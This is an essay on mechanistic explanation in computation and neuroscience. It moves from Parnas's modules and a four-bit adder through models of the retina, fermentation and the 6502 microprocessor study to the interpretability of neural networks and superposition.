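### Hiding design decisions

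Software engineers create narrow interfaces on purpose. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program into modules. The program takes a list of lines, generates every version of each line that can be made by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. The first division has a module for each step (input, shifting, alphabetising and output) and another that controls their sequence. These modules share tables in memory, so programmers have to write each one to fit the tables' format. In the second division, each module hides a design decision from the others. For example, one module stores the lines, and the others can get a character only by calling a function with the line, word and character numbers.

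Both versions pack four characters into each word of memory. A programmer who wants to store them differently has to alter every module in the first version, but only the storage module in the second.

Designed systems tend to have narrow interfaces because these help the people who build them. Separate teams can work without much communication, change one module without touching the rest, and study the system one module at a time. Parnas judged that the system could be understood only as a whole under the first division. But designers don't always produce narrow interfaces. Parnas thought most programmers would choose something like the first division, and he admitted that the shifting module in the second revealed too much, because its specification unnecessarily fixed the order of the shifted lines.

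Parnas also pointed out that the two versions might be identical once assembled into a running program. The modules exist in the source code and in the division of labour among programmers. To make the program fast, an assembler may insert the instructions of one module into another, blurring the boundary between them. Someone who has only the running code may therefore fail to find modules that the designers used. The boundary in the adder is easier to find because the carry travels along a physical wire.

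### Whether the mechanism settles what is computed

Many philosophers doubt that a system's mechanism is enough to determine what it computes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oron Shagrir holds that computation is the processing of representations, so what a system computes depends partly on what its states stand for. Frances Egan distinguishes computational states by their mathematical contents, which are the numbers, functions and other mathematical objects that a theory of the system assigns to them.

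The adder shows why such views are attractive, because nothing in the circuit determines whether a high voltage counts as 1 or 0. If it counts as 1, the circuit turns 6 and 3 into 9. If it counts as 0, the same voltages stand for 9 and 12 at the input and 22 at the output, with the last carry as a fifth digit. The carry into stage 1, which is always low, now counts as 1, so the device computes a + b + 1.

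Piccinini can reply that 0 and 1 are only labels. The mechanism determines how the device turns some patterns of high and low voltage into others, and he treats the circuit's addition as an operation on strings of numerals rather than numbers. In *Does Computation Require Representation?* he adds that people can program a computer to alphabetise meaningless strings of letters. This is enough to explain the adder's behaviour. When the carry out of stage 2 sticks at a low voltage, the output voltages are the same on both readings, and only the description of the error changes, from 4 too low to 4 too high. But on this view, the claim that the device adds 6 and 3 depends on how people use it as well as on its inner workings.

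Other critics, including Sabrina Haimovici and Dimitri Coelho Mollo, argue that a medium-independent description is too abstract to be mechanistic. A diagram of gates leaves out what the parts are made of, and if one adds the transistors, the explanation no longer covers the vacuum-tube version. Fuentes replies by distinguishing orders of mechanism. The transistor circuit is a first-order mechanism, and the diagram of gates describes a second-order one. The parts of a second-order mechanism are general components that recur in many devices, such as gates in digital computers or integrators in analogue ones. Two devices share a second-order mechanism if their general components are the same, do the same things and interact in the same way. Saying only that a device adds names no parts, so for Fuentes it describes the phenomenon without explaining it mechanistically. This is a good answer to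 the objection, because a diagram of gates can be wrong about a device that adds perfectly, such as the one with 256 stored answers, which has no carry between its second and third digits.

Rusanen and Lappi accept that mechanistic explanation may extend to Marr's algorithmic level, but think the computational level also explains, in a different way. For example, the carry from stage 2 goes to the stage that adds fours because two twos make four, which is a fact about arithmetic. They are right that no list of gates contains this fact. But this fact explains why the adder needs this organisation, not how the organisation produces the answer.

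Maley, in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, criticizes the notion of medium independence. A cylinder lock responds only to the shape of a key. If sensitivity to only a few differences is enough for medium independence, the lock computes. If the rule must instead be one that people have already specified without reference to any medium, Maley argues, the account excludes brains, because neural processes don't seem to follow such rules. Fuentes accepts that the lock computes, provided its function is to admit only people who present the right pattern, since a magnetic card reader does the same job with different materials. A garden sprinkler whose speed depends only on water pressure does not compute, because it waters the lawn equally well over a wide range of speeds. This deals with both examples, but whether the lock computes now depends on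 how broadly one describes its function.

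## When a computational model explains and when it only describes

The device that stores 256 sums gives the same answers as the four-bit adder, so an accurate description of the answers fits both. Anyone with the circuit diagram can tell the two apart, but neuroscientists rarely have such a diagram. They write equations and programs that reproduce what a nerve cell, a brain region or a person does, and then have to decide whether these explain anything or only summarise the data.

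Kaplan and Craver call a model phenomenal if it describes what goes into a mechanism, what comes out and what modulates it, but not the relevant causal structure in between. Siegel and Craver say that using such a model to explain how the mechanism works is like saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue". Phenomenal models are still useful, because a precise description of the inputs and outputs specifies what a mechanistic explanation has to account for.

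### The mapping requirement

*The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011) proposes a test for explanatory models, the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement. The model's variables must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism behind the phenomenon, and the mathematical dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the components.

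A model can name real parts and still connect them wrongly. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, imagines that a neuron's membrane vibrates slightly whenever a chemical signal reaches it, and that the vibration has no further effect. In a flawed model, the signal causes the vibration, and the vibration lets calcium into the far end of the cell. This model would correctly predict when the cell passes the signal on. Every event in it really happens, but the vibration does not let the calcium in.

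It is less clear how many of the variables must correspond to something in the mechanism. Chirimuuta (2013), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, points out that Kaplan and Craver's wording seems to require this of every variable, which would rule out any model with a dummy variable. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, holds instead that models explain to the extent that they describe the mechanism, so a model that maps onto it only partly can explain a little. Siegel and Craver also require a model to reveal only some details of the mechanism.

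### A receptive field in one equation

The cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain, called retinal ganglion cells, each respond to light in a small patch of the retina, the cell's receptive field. In many of them, light in the middle of the patch makes the cell fire faster, and light in the ring around it makes the cell fire more slowly. In 1965 Robert Rodieck captured this pattern with the difference between two bell-shaped curves, or Gaussians:

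w(r) = A × e^(−r²/a²) − B × e^(−r²/b²).

Here r is the distance from the middle of the field, and w(r) is the weight given to light at that distance. A and a are the height and width of the narrow central curve, and B and b are the height and width of the wide surrounding one. Multiplying the light at each point by its weight and adding up the results gives the change in the cell's firing rate.

Suppose b is three times a, and B is a tenth of A. On a scale where the central curve alone would contribute at most 100, a spot of light with radius a raises the firing rate by 54. The response peaks at about 70 when the radius is 1.6a, falls to 43 at 3a, and is 10 when light covers the whole field. Real ganglion cells also respond strongly to small spots and weakly to even light.

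Researchers find A, a, B and b by fitting the equation to recordings of the cell's output, not by measuring parts of the retina. The width a depends on the blur from the eye's lens, the spacing of the light-sensitive cells and the reach of the ganglion cell's branches, so it doesn't belong to any one part. The curves never fall to zero, although no cell collects light from the entire retina. The minus sign doesn't have to stand for one signal being subtracted from another, because the equation is the same whether two groups of cells carry the two signals separately, with one inhibiting the other, or each point on the retina has a single connection to the cell, with weight w(r).

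Researchers would have to add the cells in between to turn the equation into a mechanistic model. Light-sensitive cells pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells. Horizontal cells collect signals from a wider area and damp those of the light-sensitive cells, and amacrine cells do something similar closer to the ganglion cells. A model with variables for each kind of cell's activity and terms for the strength and delay of their connections could satisfy both parts of the requirement. It would also predict how the response changes if a drug silences the horizontal cells. With the original equation, researchers could only fit a new value of B after the experiment.

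According to Chirimuuta, Kaplan uses this case, along with models of the nerve impulse and motor control, to argue that neuroscientists improve their models by adding biological detail as they discover it. On Kaplan's graded version of the requirement, even the bare equation might explain a little if its two curves match a direct pathway and a sideways one, which only evidence about the cells can show.

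### Sketches, schemas and models that are accurate enough

Most models fall between a bare input-output equation and a full account of the mechanism. Craver calls a model with gaps a mechanism sketch. Some gaps are obvious, such as boxes with question marks. Filler words like "process", "encode" or "represent" hide others by suggesting an activity without specifying it. A mechanism schema has fewer gaps, and an ideally complete model leaves out nothing relevant.

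Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, points out that this scale mixes up omissions and errors. A model that divides the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, into three areas leaves out a lot but gets nothing wrong, while a model that includes a nonexistent area contains a mistake that more detail won't fix. Weiskopf treats the difference between how-possibly and how-actually models separately, because it depends on how much evidence supports the model. A how-possibly model can therefore still be true, as when it is a lucky guess.

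Since no model is exact in every respect, Craver and Lindley Darden also speak of how-actually-enough models, which are accurate enough for the purpose at hand. The diagram of gates is accurate enough for replacing a faulty gate in the adder, but not for making the adder faster, because it leaves out how long each gate takes.

Functional analysis divides a capacity into simpler ones without necessarily assigning them to parts. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini and Craver argue that it is an incomplete description of a mechanism rather than a different way of explaining. Some part has to exercise each simpler capacity, and the part's structure limits what it can do. Once researchers identify the parts, the functional analysis becomes a mechanistic explanation. If Piccinini and Craver are right, psychologists and neuroscientists describe different aspects of the same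 mechanisms, and psychology isn't independent of neuroscience.

Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, considers a counterexample from Lawrence Shapiro, based on an experiment by Saul Sternberg. People saw a list of digits, then a single digit, and had to decide whether it had been on the list. They took as long to answer when it had been on the list as when it hadn't. If they had stopped at the first match, a list of six digits would have required 3.5 comparisons on average when the digit was there and 6 when it wasn't. Sternberg concluded that people compare the digit with the whole list before they answer. This explains why the two times are equal, whichever brain cells do the comparing. Rumana accepts this, but defends Piccinini and Craver's claim that explanations must include the parts when they cover everything that contributed to one person's answer on one occasion.

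Piccinini and Craver's claim is weaker as a description of what psychologists do. Stinson's *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models* (2013) compares psychologists' models of attention, in which a filter lets some information through, with neurobiologists' models of the channels that let sodium into a cell. Over time, neurobiologists filled in the parts of the channel, whereas psychologists produced better flow charts. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* similarly objects that Piccinini and Craver defend a claim about what functional analyses are with reasons about what they should be. Still, a flow chart can have gaps that only facts about the brain would fill, whether or not psychologists want to fill them.

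### Components with no counterpart in the brain

Weiskopf argues that psychologists' models can explain even if their components don't correspond to parts of the brain. One of his examples is JIM, a seven-layer object-recognition program by John Hummel and Irving Biederman. The early layers find edges and corners, later ones combine these into simple solids such as blocks and cones, and the last one identifies the object from the solids and their arrangement. Like people, JIM recognises objects about as well when they change size, move across the field of view or appear in mirror image, but does worse when the picture is rotated.

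A given layer may not correspond to any area of the brain, since most tasks involve many brain regions and most regions take part in many tasks. Hummel and Biederman also gave JIM links that carry signals at infinite speed, which can't exist, so that units responding to the same solid would fire together. Weiskopf nevertheless thinks that models of this sort explain, because psychologists can run them under new conditions, damage them, and work out what would have happened if things had been different. He also denies that they are sketches, because making them more detailed would add functional components, not nerve cells.

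Mechanists can answer part of this by allowing components to be spread out. Hochstein writes in *Mechanistic Mayhem* that the New Mechanists don't require parts to have clear boundaries or a single location. If some widespread pattern of brain activity does what a layer of JIM does, and affects the rest of the process in the same way, the layer corresponds to something real. Weiskopf objects that if parts can be smeared across the brain, it is unclear what "mechanism" still means. He would be right if any pattern could count as a part, but the pattern has to exist, and changing it has to have the effects the model predicts.

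Nothing in the brain, however, corresponds to JIM's infinitely fast links. Distant brain regions do synchronise their activity, so JIM may help to explain how synchrony lets people recognise objects, but it doesn't explain how the regions synchronise.

### Why a circuit computes what it does

Chirimuuta's objection concerns computations that recur throughout the brain. One is divisive normalisation, in which a neuron's response is its own input divided by a total that includes its neighbours' inputs. A simple version is

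response of neuron i = M × dᵢ / (σ + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ),

where dᵢ is the input that drives neuron i, M is the highest possible response and σ is a constant. If M is 100 and σ is 10, two neurons with inputs of 30 and 10 respond at 60 and 20. If brighter light raises the inputs to 300 and 100, they respond at about 73 and 24. The responses stay below the ceiling, and one is still three times the other.

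Different circuits may carry out normalisation by different means, such as inhibition between neurons or synapses that weaken with use. Chirimuuta therefore argues that the details of any one circuit explain little about why the computation is so common, and that a better explanation is that it codes information efficiently. It makes good use of a neuron's limited range of firing rates and reduces repetition between neurons. Chirimuuta cites a simulation of the fruit fly's sense of smell in which normalisation strengthened weak responses and made the responses of different neurons less correlated, as this explanation predicts. The simulation represented each neuron by a single number. Getting this result did not require breaking a mechanism into its parts, and more biological detail might have obscured it.

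In *A mechanistic perspective on canonical neural computation*, Wajnerman Paz (2017) replies that the usual interpretation of these models is mechanistic. This is plausible for the equation itself, which implies that activity in neighbouring neurons reduces each neuron's response. Experimenters can test this by silencing the neighbours. The claim about efficiency may explain why evolution or learning produced such circuits, but not how they work, because equally efficient circuits can normalise by different means. Chirimuuta also distinguishes models that explain why from models that explain how. The main disagreement is with Kaplan's view that all explanatory models in computational neuroscience are mechanistic, which looks too strong.

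### Which details count

Chirimuuta also says mechanists assume that more details are always better, but not all of them do. Kaplan wrote that a more accurate and detailed model explains better, other things being equal. But Levy and Bechtel (2013), who are also mechanists, argue in *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms* that leaving details out can help, especially when the pattern of connections is what matters.

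Their example is network motifs, small patterns that recur in many biological networks. In one motif, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z switches on only when X and Y are both active. Because Y's product takes time to build up, a brief burst of X doesn't switch on Z. This follows from the pattern and the delay, whatever the genes are. Describing the particular genes would obscure why other networks with the same pattern also don't respond to brief bursts. Boone and Piccinini (2016), in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, agree that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation doesn't need maximal detail.

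Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that they had meant relevant details, and that adding true but irrelevant ones doesn't improve an explanation. On their account, relevance depends on the question, which they state as a contrast. If the question is why the adder returns 9 and not 5 for 6 + 3, the carry out of stage 2 is relevant, because without it the answer would be 5. The sum digit of stage 1 is irrelevant, because it is the same in both answers. An explanation is complete if it includes everything that makes a difference to the contrast, however short it is.

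This answers the charge that mechanists want detail for its own sake, but it doesn't settle how far down the relevant details go. Replacing all the adder's transistors with vacuum tubes would leave the answer at 9, but breaking a single transistor could change it to 5, so by the same test the transistors seem relevant after all. Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists have no rule for picking out the right level or the right parts. An atom-by-atom model of a neuron describes real parts and causes, and so does a model that divides the neuron into four quarters, each of which changes the state of the next. Both satisfy the mapping requirement, yet neither is a good explanation of how the neuron passes on a signal. Hochstein also questions whether the models that neuroscientists treat as explanatory represent even all the relevant details.

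### What the requirement demands for a neural network

In neuroscience, the hard part is finding something in the brain for an equation to map onto. For a trained neural network, researchers with access to its files already have all the equations and weights. Every variable corresponds to an activation and every dependency to a connection, so the complete list of weights satisfies the mapping requirement. But like the atom-by-atom model of a neuron, the list doesn't distinguish the relevant details from the millions or billions of others it contains.

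The requirement is therefore mainly useful for judging simpler models proposed in place of the full network. A formula that predicts a language model's error rate on sums from the number of digits is a phenomenal model. A second network that learns to imitate the language model's answers is also only a phenomenal model, unless the two networks' inner workings correspond.

Suppose researchers claim that a network adds by carrying digits, as people do on paper. They must specify which sums the claim covers, find an activation or a pattern across many units that corresponds to the carry, and show that it affects the answer as a carry would. When the network adds 27 and 35, for example, removing the carry should change the answer from 62 to 52. The theory of causal abstraction makes such conditions precise. If the researchers report only that a certain layer "processes the digits", they have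 used a filler word. If they show only that a network of this kind could add by carrying, they have a how-possibly model. They can leave units out of the explanation, but they need evidence that those units make no relevant difference to these sums.

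## The search for parts and their functions, and its trial on a microprocessor

The mapping requirement tests an existing model. Finding a model is a separate task, and Bechtel and Richardson used the history of the life sciences to reconstruct how biologists do it. Researchers specify the phenomenon they want to explain, locate the system responsible for it, divide the system's task into operations, divide the system into parts, and assign the operations to the parts. If an assignment fails, they revise it or go back to an earlier step.

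The search can even change how researchers understand the phenomenon they set out to explain. Bechtel's *Biological Mechanisms* gives the example of metabolism, which researchers first understood as the way organisms generate heat. After Karl Lohmann discovered the molecule ATP in 1929, they came to see metabolism as converting the energy in food into a form that other processes in the cell can use. Bechtel and Richardson call such a change "reconstituting the phenomenon".

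A sensible division of the task may also fail to match the parts. James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. Someone planning such a device might list measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed, and calculating how far to move the steam valve as separate operations. No part of Watt's governor calculates anything. Two arms on a spindle swing outwards as the engine speeds up, and a linkage closes the valve as they swing. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, concludes that researchers should find out what the parts do rather than impose a task analysis on them in advance.

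### Fermentation: one enzyme, a chain, then cycles

Yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide:

C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂.

Louis Pasteur found that yeast ferments sugar in the absence of oxygen, and he attributed fermentation to the living cell. Other chemists, such as Justus von Liebig, thought fermentation was ordinary chemical breakdown. In 1897 Eduard Buchner pressed the juice out of ground-up yeast and found that it fermented sugar without any living cells. He attributed the whole process to one enzyme in the juice, which he called zymase.

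Bechtel and Richardson use the term "direct localisation" for assigning a whole activity to a single component. Paul Broca did the same in 1861 when he attributed articulate speech to one area at the front of the brain. Buchner's proposal gave chemists a place to look, but "zymase" was little more than a name for whatever in yeast juice ferments sugar. Bechtel still sees an advantage in starting with such a simple claim, because new evidence quickly shows what is wrong with it and how to revise it.

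Sugar has six carbon atoms and alcohol has two, so chemists suspected that fermentation took several steps, with three-carbon substances in between. To count as an intermediate, a substance had to be present in fermenting cells, and yeast had to break it down as fast as it breaks down sugar. Pyruvic acid met both conditions. In 1913 Carl Neuberg proposed a chain of reactions, each of which used the products of the one before. Assigning each step to its own enzyme is a complex localisation, in which several parts perform different operations and the results pass along in one direction.

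The chain was still too simple. Chemists had found that yeast juice also needs phosphate and a helper substance, or coenzyme. Bechtel (1986) recounts in *Building Interlevel Theories* that biochemists in the 1930s worked out what these do and discovered that metabolic pathways regenerate substances they used earlier. One coenzyme, NAD⁺, picks up hydrogen at a step in the middle of the pathway and gives it up at the last step, where alcohol forms. If the last step stops, the yeast runs short of NAD⁺ and the middle step stops too. Similarly, the early steps use two molecules of ATP for each molecule of glucose, and the later steps produce four, which supply the early steps with more ATP.

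A mechanism is integrated when its parts affect one another through such loops. Each enzyme still has its own reaction, but its speed depends on the others. In normal yeast, an early product of the pathway leads to a substance that slows the first step. Bechtel describes a mutant that lacks this control. It uses ATP unchecked in the first steps and fails to grow even with plenty of glucose and an otherwise intact pathway, which a list of the enzymes and their reactions would not explain.

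Bechtel (2011), in *Mechanism and Biological Explanation*, thinks scientists need a sequential account before they can recognise departures from it, because people naturally imagine changes one after another. But once several parts can alter what another part does, scientists can no longer reliably work out how the whole system behaves by going through the steps in their heads, and they need a computational model.

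### Where the search can fail

Fixing the phenomenon doesn't require the system to be decomposable, and locating the system responsible requires only that it be reasonably separate from its surroundings. For the next steps, the task must consist of simpler operations, and the system must have parts that carry them out. Studying a part in isolation can mislead. An enzyme's speed, for example, depends on the concentrations of the substances around it. But Bechtel says the parts need only be independent to a first approximation, enough for researchers to say what each one does.

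Bechtel and Richardson treat decomposition as a fallible strategy and describe what researchers can do when it fails. Researchers who cannot localise a function in a single part can look for several parts, and if a linear chain does not explain the behaviour, they can look for feedback. Even this may not work in some highly interconnected networks, where behaviour depends much more on how the units are connected than on separate tasks they perform. The explanation then has to come mainly from the network's organisation. Some scientists who gave up on decomposition ended up describing what the system does without explaining it. One was the nineteenth-century physiologist Pierre Flourens, who held that the cerebral hemispheres act as a whole.

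Burnston (2021), in *Getting over Atomism*, criticises the inference that decomposition fails whenever parts interact strongly or behave differently in different contexts. Fermentation supports this criticism, since its enzymes constantly affect one another and biochemists can still say which reaction each one speeds up.

### A processor treated as if it were a brain

Biologists have no known right answer to check their explanations against, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understood. The system was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A group called Visual6502 had removed the casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. The group's simulation reproduces the state of every transistor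 and the voltage on every wire.

Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as if they were an animal's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each, with nobody playing. They hoped the analyses would lead towards the explanation of how a processor works that engineering students learn. In that explanation, the processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. An arithmetic unit may then add two numbers held in small stores called registers, and the result goes to a register or back to memory.

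First, they damaged the processor by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first frame:

| Effect of the damage | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games failed | 1,560 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| No game failed | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) The 186 transistors perform simple functions, such as helping to add two digits, although they look as if they specialise in particular games. A transistor necessary only for *Donkey Kong* and another necessary only for *Space Invaders* form a double dissociation, in which damage to each of two parts impairs a different function and leaves the other intact. Neuropsychologists often take this pattern as evidence of separate mechanisms, but the chip has no mechanism specific to *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording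 doubt that the pattern would extend to other games.

Jonas and Kording then recorded the transistors' activity, counting each switch from off to on as the equivalent of a nerve impulse. Neuroscientists often plot a neuron's firing rate against some property of a stimulus, which gives its tuning curve. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. None of the five presented as examples is directly related to brightness. The tuning probably arose because the chip does different things at different stages of a game.

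The correlations were also misleading. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that the transistors work independently, but a model that assumed independence badly mispredicted how many would switch together. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those recorded from brains, but they were only by-products of the computation.

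Another method, Granger causality, tests whether the past of one signal helps predict another. It correctly indicated that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. However, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall*, and in *Donkey Kong* it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

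Two analyses came closer to the processor's design. One sorted transistors near three of the registers by how they were connected, and found groups that store digits, invert signals or control access to a shared set of wires. The other was dimensionality reduction, which summarises the activity of many units with a few signals. Jonas and Kording used six signals for all 3,510 transistors because that number gave the most interpretable results. Two of the six followed the two phases of the processor's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but they don't explain how it decodes an instruction or adds two numbers.

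The methods did not find the processor's known parts for several reasons. The clock and the program make many transistors switch in regular patterns, whether or not those transistors do related jobs. The dimensionality reduction could find only linear relations, but transistors respond nonlinearly to their inputs. None of the methods searched for parts within parts, such as gates inside an adder inside an arithmetic unit. Jonas and Kording also remark that they could have looked for adders if they had known the processor contained them.

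### Whether it was a fair test

One complaint is that games are the wrong phenomena to explain. The processor carries out instructions, and the program determines which game appears on the screen. If only *Donkey Kong* uses a particular instruction while starting up, a transistor that matters only for that instruction will seem specific to *Donkey Kong*.

The four-bit adder shows how much the choice of phenomenon matters. Suppose an experimenter holds the carry out of stage 2 at 0 and tests only three sums, 6 + 3, 4 + 1 and 8 + 5. Only 6 + 3 comes out wrong, so the carry looks like a part for adding 6 and 3. Testing all 256 sums would reveal the regular pattern of errors that points to a carry from the twos to the fours. Jonas and Kording tested three behaviours and recorded only whether each started.

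They largely concede the point, saying that the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation or if they had controlled exactly what code it ran. But they argue that neuroscientists face the same problem, since it is extremely difficult or impossible to find a behaviour that uses only one aspect of the brain.

Another objection is that single transistors are too small a unit to study. A gate consists of several transistors and an adder of many gates, so damaging one transistor rarely removes a whole operation. Jonas and Kording accept that removing something larger, such as the console's graphics chip, might show roughly what it is for, but they deny that knowing where a function is located amounts to understanding it. They are right, because this would be a direct localisation, like Buchner's attribution of fermentation to zymase.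 Choosing larger pieces also requires some idea of what the parts are, which is what the experimenters were trying to find out.

The study is therefore better evidence about the separate methods than about Bechtel and Richardson's procedure as a whole. Jonas and Kording took their units from the wiring diagram and their behaviours from the available games. They didn't propose operations and then look for parts that perform them, or revise a failed proposal. Brains also differ from the chip because they are noisy, redundant and able to reorganise after damage. But the experiment does show that having a complete record of a system's activity and being able to change any part of the system are not enough to reveal its components.

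### The same search in a neural network

Experimenters can do much the same things to a trained neural network as to the simulated processor, but, as with a brain, nobody has a list of its working parts. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that sufficiently complex AI systems are best studied as biologists study organisms. They say researchers should combine decomposition, localisation and experiments, and revise their hypotheses as they go. Marcin Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, similarly recommends decomposition, localisation and recomposition, which means putting the parts back together to check that they produce the phenomenon.

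Kästner and Crook's main example is InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. For each unit in the early layers, Chris Olah and colleagues first generated an image that activates it as strongly as possible. They then sorted the units into families by what each seemed to detect. One family appeared to detect curves. They traced its connections back towards the input and found that units sensitive to simple edges feed into units for lines and rough curves, which feed into the curve detectors. These connections involve about 50,000 weights.

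The units might instead have been detecting particular curved objects. To rule this out, the researchers tested the units on artificial curves and found that the response didn't depend on colour or on whether the shape was filled in. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of how the circuit works. The new network responded to the same images much as the original did.

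This last test is the most convincing, because it shows that the organisation they described is sufficient to produce the responses, and they had also found that organisation in the original's weights. It explains how the network detects curves, but not how it classifies photographs. InceptionV1 is also a favourable case, since its engineers limited each early unit to a small patch of the image and arranged the layers so that simple shapes could combine into complicated ones.

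Kästner and Crook think that knowing a network's organisation also helps to predict its failures. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. Researchers found units in the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand.

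They also respond to the objection that networks are too big to explain in this way. GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters. They argue that nobody has to examine these one by one, because patterns recur. In InceptionV1, many units detect the same shape at different angles. Another objection is that networks don't divide into parts with different functions. They answer that the parts may be spread across many neurons, that decomposability is a matter of degree, and that the only way to find out how far a given network can be decomposed is to try.

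Training can divide a task among parts. Bechtel cites a 1991 experiment in which Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto trained three small networks together with a fourth that selected which of them would respond. The task was to report either what letter was shown or where it was. One network came to handle location and another identity, although nobody had assigned them these roles. But the three networks were separate from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that a single large network would divide itself up in the same way.

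Kästner and Crook are more optimistic about neural networks than about brains, partly because researchers know all the weights and can carry out any experiment precisely. They can also design networks to be easier to study. The three kinds of system compare as follows:

| | Brain | Simulated 6502 | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wiring** | Known only in part | Known | Known, including every weight |
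| **Recording every unit** | Nearly possible in very small animals | Possible | Possible |
| **Exact copies to experiment on** | None | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| **Changing one unit** | Difficult, often with side effects | Easy and exact | Easy and exact |
| **Documents that name the working parts** | None | Available for checking the results | None beyond the architecture |
| **Other clues to the parts** | Anatomy, cell types, development, related species | Layout of the chip | Layers, attention heads, training data |

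Good access to a system makes a wrong hypothesis easy to reject. A researcher can damage one copy of a network, leave another intact and give both the same input, so that any difference in their output comes from the damage. Biologists can rarely do this, since no two animals are identical and an injured brain may reorganise itself.

Access helps less with finding the right hypothesis. Jonas and Kording had the same advantages with the processor, and their analyses still didn't identify its parts. Biologists get many hypotheses from visible structure. An anatomist can see that the heart has valves before knowing what they do, and can compare them with the valves of other species. In a neural network, the visible divisions are the layers, heads and units that engineers laid out before training, and these may not be the working parts.

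## What counts as a part of a neural network

Neurons, attention heads and layers are the obvious parts to try first. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks don't naturally divide into these parts, and that how to divide them remains a central unsolved problem. Researchers have since looked for parts in patterns of activation and in the weights.

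### Neurons, heads and layers

To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what those inputs have in common. This worked well for the curve detectors in InceptionV1 but rarely works as well in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming code and proper names. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When one is active, it is hard to say what the network has detected, and removing it disrupts several things at once.

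Attention heads are easier to observe, because each one assigns an attention weight to every earlier token, and these weights indicate where it gets its information. A previous-token head, for example, gets most of its information from the token just before the current one. But a head may do several unrelated jobs, or share a job with other heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that in a small language model with an obvious previous-token head, other heads in the same layer also attended to the previous token. They traced this behaviour to two components of the layer's parameters that span several heads. When they removed the interaction between the two components, attention to recent tokens collapsed in all the heads where it had been strong or moderate.

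Layers are too coarse to treat as parts, because a single layer contributes to much of what a network does. Some representations also seem to span several layers, so dividing the network by layers would split them.

### More features than dimensions

The activations of a layer with n neurons are a list of n numbers, or a point in a space with n dimensions. Each neuron is one axis of that space. If the network represents features as directions, those directions need not line up with the axes. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, one as the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the other as (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but each feature can still be read off exactly. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out that, in general, neurons can be polysemantic even when the features don't overlap at all.

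A network may also represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Only n directions can be at right angles to one another in n dimensions, so some features have to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data.

Take three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

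If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the layer's activation is the sum h = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + x₃f₃. A later unit can read feature 1 by multiplying h by f₁, number by number, and adding the results. Because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, this yields

f₁ · h = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃.

The reading therefore picks up −0.5 of each other active feature, an error known as interference. An ordinary unit that turns negative numbers into zero can remove some of it:

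| Active features (strength 1) | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the result is perfect. When two are active, both come out at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is active on 1 input in 100, independently of the others, only about 1 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, 57 per cent do. A network that represents rare features in this way can therefore represent a third feature with only occasional errors.

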